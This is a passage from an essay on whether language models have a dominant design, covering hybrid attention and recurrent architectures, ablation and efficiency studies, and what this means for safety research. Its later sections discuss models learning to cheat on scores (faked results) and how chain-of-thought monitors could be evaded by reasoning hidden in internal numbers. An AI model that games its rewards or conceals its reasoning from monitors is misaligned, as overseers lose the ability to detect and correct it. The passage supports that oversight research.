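Normalisation has changed with less obvious progress. The original transformer rescaled numbers after each layer, while GPT-2 rescaled them before each layer. OLMo 2, an open model from January 2025, moved rescaling back to after the layer, and Google's Gemma 3 used both positions. OLMo 2's developers found that their version trained more stably, but Raschka points out that they added another normalisation step at the same time, so we can't tell how much the move itself helped. These changes may not have made much difference to the finished models.

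Residual connections stayed the same for the longest time. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, each layer's output is added to its input. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that a layer in Kimi K3 can instead give more weight to the outputs of some earlier layers than others, based on attention scores. Moonshot AI therefore added attention between layers of the network, even though it removed most of the attention between positions in the text. Raschka reports that this adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model, for a small but consistent improvement.

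The residual path also helps explain why the other parts are easy to replace. Each layer in K3, whether recurrent or attention, receives 7,168 numbers per token and returns 7,168. This shared format works as an interface inside the network, much like the standard connections on the System/360. A developer can replace a layer with a new one that fits the interface, but still has to train it.

The table leaves out changes in how the layers are connected, which Henderson and Clark would call architectural innovation. Some developers have begun to run some layers more than once. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106 layers' worth of calculation. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash divides its 40 layers equally between an encoder and a decoder. The original transformer also had an encoder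 and a decoder, but GPT-2 did not.

These models are evidence against the simplest version of the theory's prediction, in which the arrangement stays fixed and only the parts change. But they still stack attention and feed-forward layers, and there are too few of them to show that the industry is adopting a new arrangement.

### What the gallery counts show

The gallery held 138 models on 2 December 2026. Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts them by the mechanisms they use:

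| Mechanism | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention and close relatives | 96 | 70% |
| Latent attention and close relatives | 36 | 26% |
| Linear-attention hybrids | 23 | 17% |
| Mamba or mLSTM recurrent layers | 9 | 7% |
| Classic multi-head attention | 4 | 3% |
| No self-attention | 1 | 1% |

Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. If 32 heads share 8 sets, the model stores a quarter as many keys and values for earlier text. Latent attention stores keys and values in compressed form, then expands them for use. In tests that DeepSeek published with an earlier model, latent attention performed better than the classic version, while grouped-query attention performed worse.

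The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. For example, Kimi K3 counts under both latent attention and linear-attention hybrids. Only xLSTM 7B, a purely recurrent model, has no self-attention.

These figures strongly suggest that developers of open models have kept attention while changing its form. But they don't measure market share, because the gallery is one author's selection, it leaves out closed models whose designs are secret, and a small research model counts as much as one with millions of users. The gallery also includes derivatives, so Kimi K3 effectively appears three times, as the original, as Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro, and as a version that the company Fireworks trained to reason more briefly.

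The totals also combine models from different years. By the dates in Raschka's gallery, the share of models with recurrent layers rose from 18% (8 of 45) in the first half of 2026 to 33% (16 of 48) from July to late November. At least four of those 16 were further-trained versions of models already in the gallery, so new designs spread more slowly than these figures suggest. Still, Upstage, Ant Group and Zhipu AI independently adopted Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in K3, and released models with it within about ten months of Moonshot AI publishing it.

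Older designs also remained competitive. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team moved hybrid layers from a side project into its main series, while MiniMax released M2.5 with ordinary grouped-query attention in every layer. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, reports that M2.5 was much more popular than Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5 on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many companies' models. Raschka thinks this was partly because M2.5 was smaller and had a low price. Customers probably chose it for its price and capability, and few would have known or cared which attention layers it had.

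### How a hybrid model works

Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent, and 24 use latent attention. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in a recurrent layer stores its summary of earlier text in a 128-by-128 table of numbers. The table stays the same size however long the text is.

For each new token, the layer:

1. fades the old contents of the table;
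2. uses the token's key to look up the value currently stored under it;
3. compares that with the token's new value;
4. corrects the table by part of the difference.

As a formula:

new table = faded table + rate × key × (new value − stored value)

Suppose the faded table returns 5 for a key of length 1, and the new value is 9. With an update rate of 0.5, the table will then return 7. The simplest linear attention would add 9 to 5 and return 14, even if the new value was meant to replace the old one. Gated DeltaNet, an earlier layer of this type, uses one fading rate for the whole table. Kimi Delta Attention learns a separate fading rate for each channel, so some information can fade quickly while other information lasts longer.

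A fixed-size table cannot store everything exactly. Two keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles, and if each key is a list of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another. In a text with a million tokens, many keys must therefore overlap, so looking up one returns its value mixed with values from others. This may be fine for following a document's topic, but it is a problem if the user wants an exact account number from page 300.

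Latent-attention layers avoid this problem by keeping a separate, compressed record of every token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that K3 uses latent attention in every fourth layer from layer 4 to layer 92, and again in layer 93. K3 can therefore recover information a few layers after a recurrent layer has blurred it.

Developers seem to agree on keeping some attention layers but not on how many. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Ling 2.5 has seven. Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Raschka considers this ratio more informative than the label "hybrid", but warns that we can't attribute differences in quality or speed to it without experiments that hold the rest of the model constant.

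### What changed in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The model kept all 69 recurrent layers and replaced the attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a competitor's method. This method works much like the sparse attention in MiniMax's M3, except that its indexer, the component that selects which positions to attend to, picks up to 2,048 individual positions instead of 16 blocks. That is about 0.2% of the positions in a text at K3.1 Pro's limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

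The saving is in calculation, not memory. The model has to keep its records of all earlier tokens, because the indexer may select any of them later. It also has to store something for the indexer to search. Raschka's gallery puts K3's memory at 27 kibibytes per token and K3.1 Pro's at 33. The extra 6 kibibytes are what we would expect if each of the 24 layers stored 128 more numbers per token at two bytes each:

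24 × 128 × 2 = 6,144 bytes

Moonshot AI changed the attention layers in K3 without pretraining a new model. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3, with the same number of weights and much more post-training. Its score on Artificial Analysis's overall index rose from about 44 to about 55, and Moonshot AI cut the price by around a third. The extra reinforcement learning may account for all of the improvement, but the new attention layers did not prevent it.

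In this case, a part changed while the design around it stayed the same. By contrast, MiniMax's attempt to convert a model to sliding windows made the model worse at long texts. One likely reason is that a sliding window permanently hides distant tokens from a layer, whereas sparse attention can still select any of them. A part is therefore easier to replace when the new version closely reproduces what the rest of the model relies on.

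### When does gradual replacement create a new design?

K3.1 Pro is a modified K3, but it differs from GPT-2 in at least five of the six parts in the earlier table. We may never find where a new design begins if we compare each model only with the one before it, but almost any modern model looks new compared with GPT-2.

Moonshot AI's own changes were less gradual than this suggests. From K2 in July 2025 to K2.7 Code in June 2026, the company kept essentially the same text architecture. K3 then changed the position encoding, activation, attention, expert layers and residual connections together. Most of these changes had already appeared in smaller models, and Raschka describes K3 as a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. A company's research models can therefore change a lot while its main products stay stable for a long time.

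We could try one of three rules for deciding whether K3 is a transformer. The loosest requires at least one attention layer. A stricter rule requires attention in most of the layers that move information between positions, and does not count linear attention as attention. The third requires the model to work on the same operational principle as a transformer. We can take that principle from Giunti and Garavaglia's idea that the text itself determines some of the weights that process it.

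| Model | Attention layers | Recurrent layers | Any attention | Mostly attention | Same principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 69 | yes | no | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 | 69 | yes | no | yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 | 48 | yes | no | yes |
| Ling 2.5 | 10 | 70 | yes | no | yes |
| xLSTM 7B | 0 | all | no | no | yes |

All four hybrids count as transformers if any use of attention is enough, but none do if most layers must use it. They also belong with transformers under the shared principle, but so does xLSTM, which has no self-attention. Rush and Frankle left this ambiguity in their wager by not defining "Transformer-like".

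The choice of rule also changes the transformer's share of the gallery. If any attention is enough, 137 of the 138 models qualify. If most layers must use attention, the share falls to about three-quarters, because nearly all the hybrids have mostly recurrent layers and several of Liquid AI's models rely mainly on short convolutions. If every layer must use full attention, as in GPT-2, only 45 models, about a third, appear to qualify. The rest use recurrent layers, convolutions, sliding windows or some form of sparse or compressed attention.

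None of these rules is clearly right. Requiring only one attention layer is too generous, since a developer could replace 99 layers out of 100 and still have a transformer. Counting layers treats them all as equally important, although K3 might lose much more from the removal of its 24 attention layers than from the removal of 24 recurrent ones. The shared principle fits Murmann and Frenken's theory best, but that principle can be described in more than one way. If we define a transformer by its ability to look back at a separate record of every earlier token, K3 combines two principles and xLSTM uses a different one.

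A more useful test would be to replace a hybrid's remaining attention layers, retrain the model and see which abilities it loses. If it could no longer find exact details in long texts, attention would still be essential, even in a minority of layers. If it lost almost nothing, there would be little reason to keep calling the hybrid a transformer.

### Which levels have stayed fixed

The theory's prediction holds up well for the learning method. Developers have kept gradient descent while changing optimisers and nearly every part of the network. The prediction also fits the training sequence, since Moonshot AI could replace K3's full attention during post-training without changing the order of the stages. At the interface, Moonshot AI offers K3 in formats compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, even though the model has an unusual mix of layers.

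The evidence is more mixed for the transformer. Since 2019, it has kept a broad pattern in which layers that move information between positions alternate with feed-forward layers around a residual path. Within that pattern, grouped-query attention is the most common choice, but developers also use latent attention, sparse attention and several kinds of recurrent layer. The design is therefore stable if we define it as the broad pattern with some attention, but no longer stable if we require full attention throughout.

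Even where parts kept changing while the higher level stayed fixed, the stability may not have caused the change. Spending on AI and the number of companies building models both grew quickly after 2019, and more developers would probably have produced more new parts even if the higher level had not settled. To test the theory properly, we would need to know whether parts changed faster after the higher level settled than before, relative to the number of people working on them.

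Better data on models would also help. A fairer count would include each pretrained model once, record when it came out and weight it by how much people use it. Closed laboratories could contribute without revealing much by disclosing what fraction of their models' layers use full, sparse or recurrent attention. Developers could also publish the designs they tried and rejected, because a list of released models shows which changes succeeded but not how many core changes failed.

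## Which parts of an AI system affect the most functions?

People who disagree about where AI has settled on a dominant design also disagree about which of its parts are core. Murmann and Frenken would identify the core parts by counting the functions that change when each part changes, but the earlier map of a language model relied only on judgement. Researchers have measured some of these effects, usually while studying something else. Their experiments cover the layers of the network much better than the learning method, the training sequence or the interfaces.

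### Removing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes or changes one part of a system, leaves the rest alone and measures the result. If a model scores 80 on a test with a part and 72 without it, the effect of removing the part is (72 − 80) ÷ 80, or −10%.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, collected 935 ablations from 161 papers on networks for language, images, sound and other uses:

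| What the researchers did | Ablations | Share that hurt performance |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a component | 568 | 68% |
| Replaced a component with a simpler one | 154 | 72% |
| Changed a setting or minor variant | 213 | 51% |

Of the 568 removals, 19% made little difference and 13% improved performance.

The collection includes 23 removals from Mamba and related recurrent models, and all of them hurt performance. If each had an independent 68% chance of hurting, the probability that all 23 would hurt is 0.68²³, or about 1 in 7,000. Spiro concludes that Mamba's core components are tightly constrained. But the removals are not independent, since several can come from the same paper. Researchers who introduce a new design also usually want to show that it needs every part, and they would probably have taken out a useless one before publishing.

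The way Spiro gathered the data is another reason for caution. A language model extracted 795 of the ablations from papers, and Spiro collected the other 140 by hand. None of the hand-collected changes improved performance, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ones. Spiro thinks the hand-collected set missed helpful changes because it contained only removals from well-known papers. That is plausible, but extraction errors could also explain some of the gap.

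The ablations suggest that most components in published designs are useful. But even perfect data of this kind would not be enough to identify the core parts, because each ablation records one measure of performance. A part that matters only for mathematics could look as important as one that affects everything a little.

### What attention and recurrence do in a hybrid

Experiments on hybrid models come closer to counting functions because they test several abilities. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing either of the two kinds of memory in a trained hybrid. Without the keys and values stored by its attention layers, the model still answered in the right language, persona and tone, but it could not look up the value paired with a particular key. Without the recurrent layers' summary, it could still process nearby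 text but lost the language, persona and tone.

The few attention layers in these hybrids still matter for exact recall. The recurrent layers recalled no details by themselves, even though purely recurrent models can recall some, so training had apparently concentrated exact recall in the attention layers. The number of functions a part affects therefore depends on what else is in the model, and a hybrid retrained without attention might regain some of the recall it lost.

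Parts can also share a function. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers in a hybrid model build the query that the attention layers use to look up earlier text. Someone who removed only the attention layers would wrongly conclude that they alone were responsible for recall.

Removing a part to test its effect could also understate its importance. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) cites a finding by Benfeghoul and colleagues that some hybrids converted from transformers bypassed their linear-attention layers and relied on sliding-window attention. Removing the linear layers from such a model would do little harm, but they might be important in a model trained to use them. The same paper describes an experiment with 72 models, in which the linear-attention layers that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid.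 We therefore can't judge a replacement part reliably without testing it in the system it would join.

### Whether improvements carry over to other models

A new part may also work only in the system its inventors built. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in the same software, using models with about 223 million weights. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The changes that helped were usually small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the software used for the tests. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of twelve techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

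The successes included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and expert layers, all of which later became common in large models. The test was less reliable at identifying failures, because it kept the training settings fixed for most designs. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, but none matched the ordinary transformer. Five years later, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.4 ran some of its layers twice, so a related idea can work in a different model.

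Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with about 1.2 billion weights on the same 23 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on twelve tests. When they trained the unmodified model three times from different random starts, its average varied between 48.2 and 48.5, so a gain of a few tenths of a point could easily be luck. Even if none of the 19 changes had any effect, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance (1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62). After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found that two changes helped, five hurt and twelve had no clear effect.

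Their results differ a lot by part:

| Part changed | Changes tested | Best result, in points | Worst result, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10 | +0.9 | −16.1 |
| Feed-forward layers | 3 | +0.5 | about 0 |
| Normalisation | 2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Residual connections | 4 | −0.2 | −6.1 |

The table fits the idea that attention and residual connections are more central than feed-forward layers. But Zhao and colleagues tested more changes to attention, some of them drastic, and one of the feed-forward changes also altered attention. The worst attention change replaced the step that turns relevance scores into shares adding up to one.

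That change also shows that how important a part seems depends on which functions we measure. It raised the model's prediction error by only 2.4%, so judged by that alone it would have seemed nearly harmless. The largest fall in score was on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which often requires the model to find a particular earlier word. The details need some care, because the falls reported for the separate tests average at most 11 points, not 16.

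Ten of thirteen models completed training when Zhao and colleagues moved from 1.2 billion to 3 billion weights. All seven promising changes whose models completed training still helped, but the best one at the smaller size fell to sixth place. Another change that had clearly helped at the smaller size made training break down in all three attempts.

Attention over earlier layers, which Kimi K3 uses as its residual connection, did badly at both model sizes, although Moonshot AI found that it helped. It may need a larger model or different training settings, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept fixed. Their experiment therefore measures how well a new part works in a system tuned for the old one, whereas a developer adopting the part would retune the system.

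### Which changes made training more efficient

Other studies estimate how much each past change reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. These gains multiply, so researchers divide the credit using logarithms. If one change makes training 10 times as efficient and another makes it 100 times as efficient, together they make it 1,000 times as efficient, and the smaller change gets one-third of the credit (log 10 ÷ log 1,000).

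*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that fitted a formula to more than 200 models. It estimated that better methods and data had improved efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. The transformer accounted for a factor of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of data, and they did not consider their method reliable for crediting individual innovations.

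Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers with one newer part at a time replaced by an older one, to measure how much each newer part had helped. Training was 1.17 times as efficient with SwiGLU as with GELU, and 1.44 times as efficient with RoPE as with an older way of encoding position. It was 1.87 times as efficient with normalisation before each layer rather than after it, and 1.67 times as efficient with AdamW as with a simpler optimiser.

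Because these gains overlapped, the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing LSTMs with transformers, gave a 21.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. An old part does badly partly because the parts around it suit its replacement, so ablating one part at a time can exaggerate the importance of every part.

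The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale. Each tenfold increase in computing cut the transformer's avoidable error by about 19%, compared with 14% for the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, the trend gives these figures:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of credit |
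|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes and expert layers | 2.6× | 12% |

The total, about 3,360, is very uncertain. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the estimates for 2023 assume that the trend continues through roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing. If the difference between the two trends were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises an earlier version of the study for extrapolating so far, though it accepts that some innovations probably help more at larger scales.

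The experiments also left out data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven ways of building and training a transformer with seven datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

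However, the efficiency gains seem to overlap here too. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives a combined gain of about 44 times, but their direct estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years. Some of the difference could be noise.

Together, the studies suggest that the move to the transformer made models much more efficient, and that later changes to the network's parts brought much smaller gains. This fits the view that the transformer was a core change. But efficiency is only one of the functions on the earlier map. For example, grouped-query attention makes a model cheaper to run, but this would hardly show up in these figures. Patel and Han also think newer models helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

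### Why connected parts improve more slowly

If a part affects many others, engineers may need many more attempts to improve it. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied this with a model in which each component has a cost and a change to one component also affects others. Their simulation repeats these steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
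2. Find every component that it affects, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before.

Suppose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each component now costs 0.1. A change that affects one component has a 10% chance of success. A change that affects three succeeds only if the three new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³ ÷ 6, or 0.45%.

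In the long run, costs fall according to this formula:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

*d* is the number of components each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. When γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if *d* is 1 and eight times as many (2³) if *d* is 3. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate at which the cost falls.

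In this model, unlike in the earlier calculation with a 0.7 chance per function, a gain in one component can make up for a loss in another, but connections still slow improvement.

In real products, some parts have more connections than others. A component can improve whenever engineers change any part that affects it, so its progress depends on the least connected of those parts. Suppose engineers can improve attention layers only through changes that affect four components, but everything else through changes that affect two. Attention will then become the bottleneck, with an effective *d* of 4. The costs of the other components will shrink until attention accounts for most of the total cost, and progress will come in rare, large steps.

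The history of language models looks a little like this, with a large gain from the transformer and many small ones afterwards. But nobody has measured *d* or γ for a language model, and engineers do not choose changes at random. The value of *d* would also depend on how finely we divide the system, as with the earlier map.

### The study that is missing

We still need a study that counts functions directly. It would require researchers to:

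1. list the parts and functions before they see any results, with both a coarse and a fine division of the parts;
2. choose several working alternatives for each part, instead of removing it;
3. train a model with each alternative, once with the old settings and once after retuning the rest of the system;
4. score every model on all the functions, including running cost and training stability;
5. repeat the training from different random starts, and count a function as changed only if the difference is larger than the usual variation;
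6. do all this at several model sizes.

Training the system with and without retuning would help researchers separate a part's own effects from those of a poor fit with the old settings. Suppose a new attention layer changes five of eight functions under the old settings but only two after retuning. A developer could avoid the other three effects by retuning, which is a switching cost. If all five remained, the part would affect many functions however carefully the developer adapted the system. The researchers should also record the size and direction of each effect.

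A small version of the study would be feasible. Each of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-weight models took about 16 hours to train on eight chips, or 128 chip-hours. Testing three alternatives for each of eight parts, with three random starts, would take 144 runs, half before retuning and half after. Retuning would take ten trial runs per alternative, or 240 in all, and the original model would need three runs. These 387 runs would use about 50,000 chip-hours, a little over a quarter of the estimate for pretraining Olmo Hybrid. At 3 billion weights, the same study would use about nine times as many. Testing long-text recall would add to this, because it would require training on passages longer than the 1,024 tokens Zhao and colleagues used.

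The study would still work better for some levels than for others. Researchers could compare AdamW with Muon at any of these sizes, but they could not yet replace backpropagation in the same way, because nobody has pretrained more than a small language model without it. For the request format, they would have to count the programs that stop working when it changes, and that count is hard to compare with points lost on a test.

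## What a fixed level would tell us about later AI systems

If AI has a dominant design, we can use it to predict only those features of later systems that depend on the choice developers have fixed. This matters especially for AI safety, where researchers spend years on methods for understanding and controlling models and would like to know which of them will still work on new designs.

| Fixed level | What would probably carry over | What might not |
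|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Training can produce unwanted behaviour that scores well; people have to discover how the model works | Tools built for one kind of layer |
| Transformer | Tools that examine attention | Reasoning that people can read |
| Training sequence | Broad knowledge of human language; a separate stage for shaping behaviour | The behaviour itself, which each new model has to learn |
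| Interfaces | Tests that send requests and score replies; rules about access | The results of those tests |

### What follows from the learning method

If only the learning method were fixed, developers would still choose a measure of success and let training find behaviour that scores well on it. They could therefore still get behaviour they did not want, such as the faked web development results that Moonshot AI had to guard against. Replacing gradient descent with evolution strategies would not remove this problem, since the model would still learn from a score and could learn to cheat in the same way.

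Developers would also still have to discover how their models work, because nobody wrote the numbers that hold a model's knowledge. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) discusses OpenAI's reasoning models under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". Programs written by a system like AlphaEvolve would be an exception, because people can read them.

Research that relies only on this level has carried over to a new architecture before. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a network work together, began with convolutional networks. Researchers needed new formulas for transformers but could keep the general approach.

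### Whether interpretability methods transfer

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, and they have developed most of their current methods on transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tried three of these methods on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent model.

One method, steering, changes a model's behaviour by changing the numbers it computes as it runs. The researchers recorded these numbers for answers that showed a behaviour, such as making up facts, and for answers that did not. They then added the average difference between the two sets to the numbers in a new run. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. For some behaviours,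 such as flattery, steering did little in either model.

The tuned lens, which turns each layer's output into a guess at the next token, also worked on recurrent models. As in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer.

The researchers also tested probes, simple formulas that read one fact from a network's internal numbers. They fine-tuned models to give wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes only on easy prompts that mentioned "Alice". On hard "Bob" prompts, the probes could still separate right from wrong answers with a score above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

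The tuned lens transferred to Mamba and RWKV because it relies on a residual path and on normalisation before each layer, which both share with many transformers. It does not depend on attention. Paulo and colleagues were unsure whether it would suit the original transformer, which normalises after each layer. Kimi K3 has a modified residual path, so the tuned lens may need more adjustment for K3 than for an ordinary Mamba model, even though K3 contains attention.

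Methods that study attention itself are less likely to transfer. For example, researchers have found attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next, but a network without attention has no such heads. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the evidence for these heads is strongest in small models, so the findings may not apply even to the largest transformers.

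Recurrent layers raise their own questions, such as how a fixed-size summary stores information and how changing it affects later text. *X-VMamba* (2025) addresses these by using control theory to measure how much each part of the input can influence the summary. Researchers can also study hybrids by removing one kind of memory at a time, as in the experiments that separated exact recall from language and tone.

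Findings would transfer more easily if different networks learned similar concepts. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for similar concepts in a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a transformer with 70 million. They split each model's internal numbers into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. For every Mamba feature, they found the transformer feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, and classed 99.98% of these pairs as aligned.

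That figure is much less impressive than it sounds. The similarity score is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. The best pair scored only 0.41, so if each feature were active on 100 tokens, they would share about 58. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.35 after seeing the data and had no baseline for unrelated features. Two features each active on a random 55% of tokens would score about 0.38.

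Several general methods seem to work on small recurrent models but have not yet been very useful. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) says that interpretability has led to few practical improvements in state-space models, although researchers have many effective ways to steer transformers. The largest recurrent model that Paulo and colleagues tested had 7 billion weights, a tiny fraction of K3's size.

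### Character and values

If the training sequence is fixed, developers will still be able to shape a model's character at a stage after it has acquired broad knowledge. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that OpenAI built new rules for users under 18 into Astra's post-training, covering subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra then did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a test of these rules.

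Stages before post-training may also shape a model's values. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model credits its better behaviour to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A researcher who studied only post-training could therefore miss part of the cause.

A fixed training sequence also doesn't guarantee that later models will have the same values. A newly pretrained model has not been through its predecessor's post-training, so the developer has to train the desired behaviour again and check whether the training worked. If models kept learning after release, the check made at release would become less reliable over time.

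### Reasoning in readable text

People and automated monitors can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering, for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. While a standard transformer produces one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can send a result back to the first layer only by writing a token and reading it. Any sufficiently long series of steps must therefore pass through the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned language from human writing in pretraining.

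Readable reasoning thus depends on both the architecture and the training. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways to lose it:

- Developers could scale up reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, whether or not the steps are legible.
- They could train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive.
- They could train the final answers to please people, which may also affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both.
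- They could adopt architectures that let a model reason in lists of numbers without writing anything.

None of these requires developers to give up attention or change the order of the training stages.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much reasoning an architecture allows between one readable point and the next. It counts the simple operations in the longest series that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers counts as three operations, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of totals, then the last pair. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google transformer, the count is at most 11,662, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. If the model passed its final internal numbers back to the first layer for 1,000 steps without writing any text, the limit would be about 1,000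 times as high.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, a recurrent network's limit on hidden reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the text, because each update needs the result of the one before. But Paulo and colleagues explain that Mamba and RWKV, which are also recurrent, restrict their updates so that a computer can group them freely, like the numbers in the sum above. Combining a million updates in pairs takes about 20 rounds. By this measure, replacing attention with layers of this kind should not in itself allow much more hidden reasoning.

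Diffusion models show that a new design can also remain readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies a Google model that revises a whole block of text over up to 48 steps. Each step passes the next one a draft and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. The model can do up to 28.6 times as much hidden serial computation as the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret those lists, but only 1.1 times as much if they can.

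To find out which figure was more realistic, the researchers limited each list to information about the eight most likely tokens. The model's test scores did not fall, which suggests that it relied on little else. Monitors also did about as well with its reasoning as with Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for later models, particularly after much more reinforcement learning.

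The latest evidence is less encouraging. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that blamed a new architecture. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). But Gizmodo reports that Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture.

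In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that models with lower pretraining loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and machine-written data can also make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Readable reasoning could therefore decline even if the learning method, the transformer and the training sequence stayed fixed.

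Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to write more informative reasoning made it easier to monitor, though it is unclear whether the gains would survive further training.

The alternative is to interpret hidden reasoning directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe detected bad reasoning in a model's hidden steps even when its answers looked fine. But *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns previously attributed to hidden reasoning also appeared in models without it, including untrained ones. So researchers could find a convincing pattern and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

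### An inference at the wrong level

Even if leading models are still transformers in 2030, they won't necessarily write out long reasoning for people to read. A model could keep every attention layer and also pass hidden numbers back to its first layer. It would still be a transformer, but it could reason at length without writing.

The argument needs the more specific premise that long reasoning has to pass through text and that the text keeps roughly its ordinary meaning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check much of this before training begins. Its version of the depth measure counts an output as readable only if the model learned from pretraining to produce human-understandable material there. It also requires that developers have not added new kinds of output, such as blends of several tokens, or changed the model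 to treat its text as code for something else. Among open models, depth by this measure has grown slowly and mostly in line with the number of layers.

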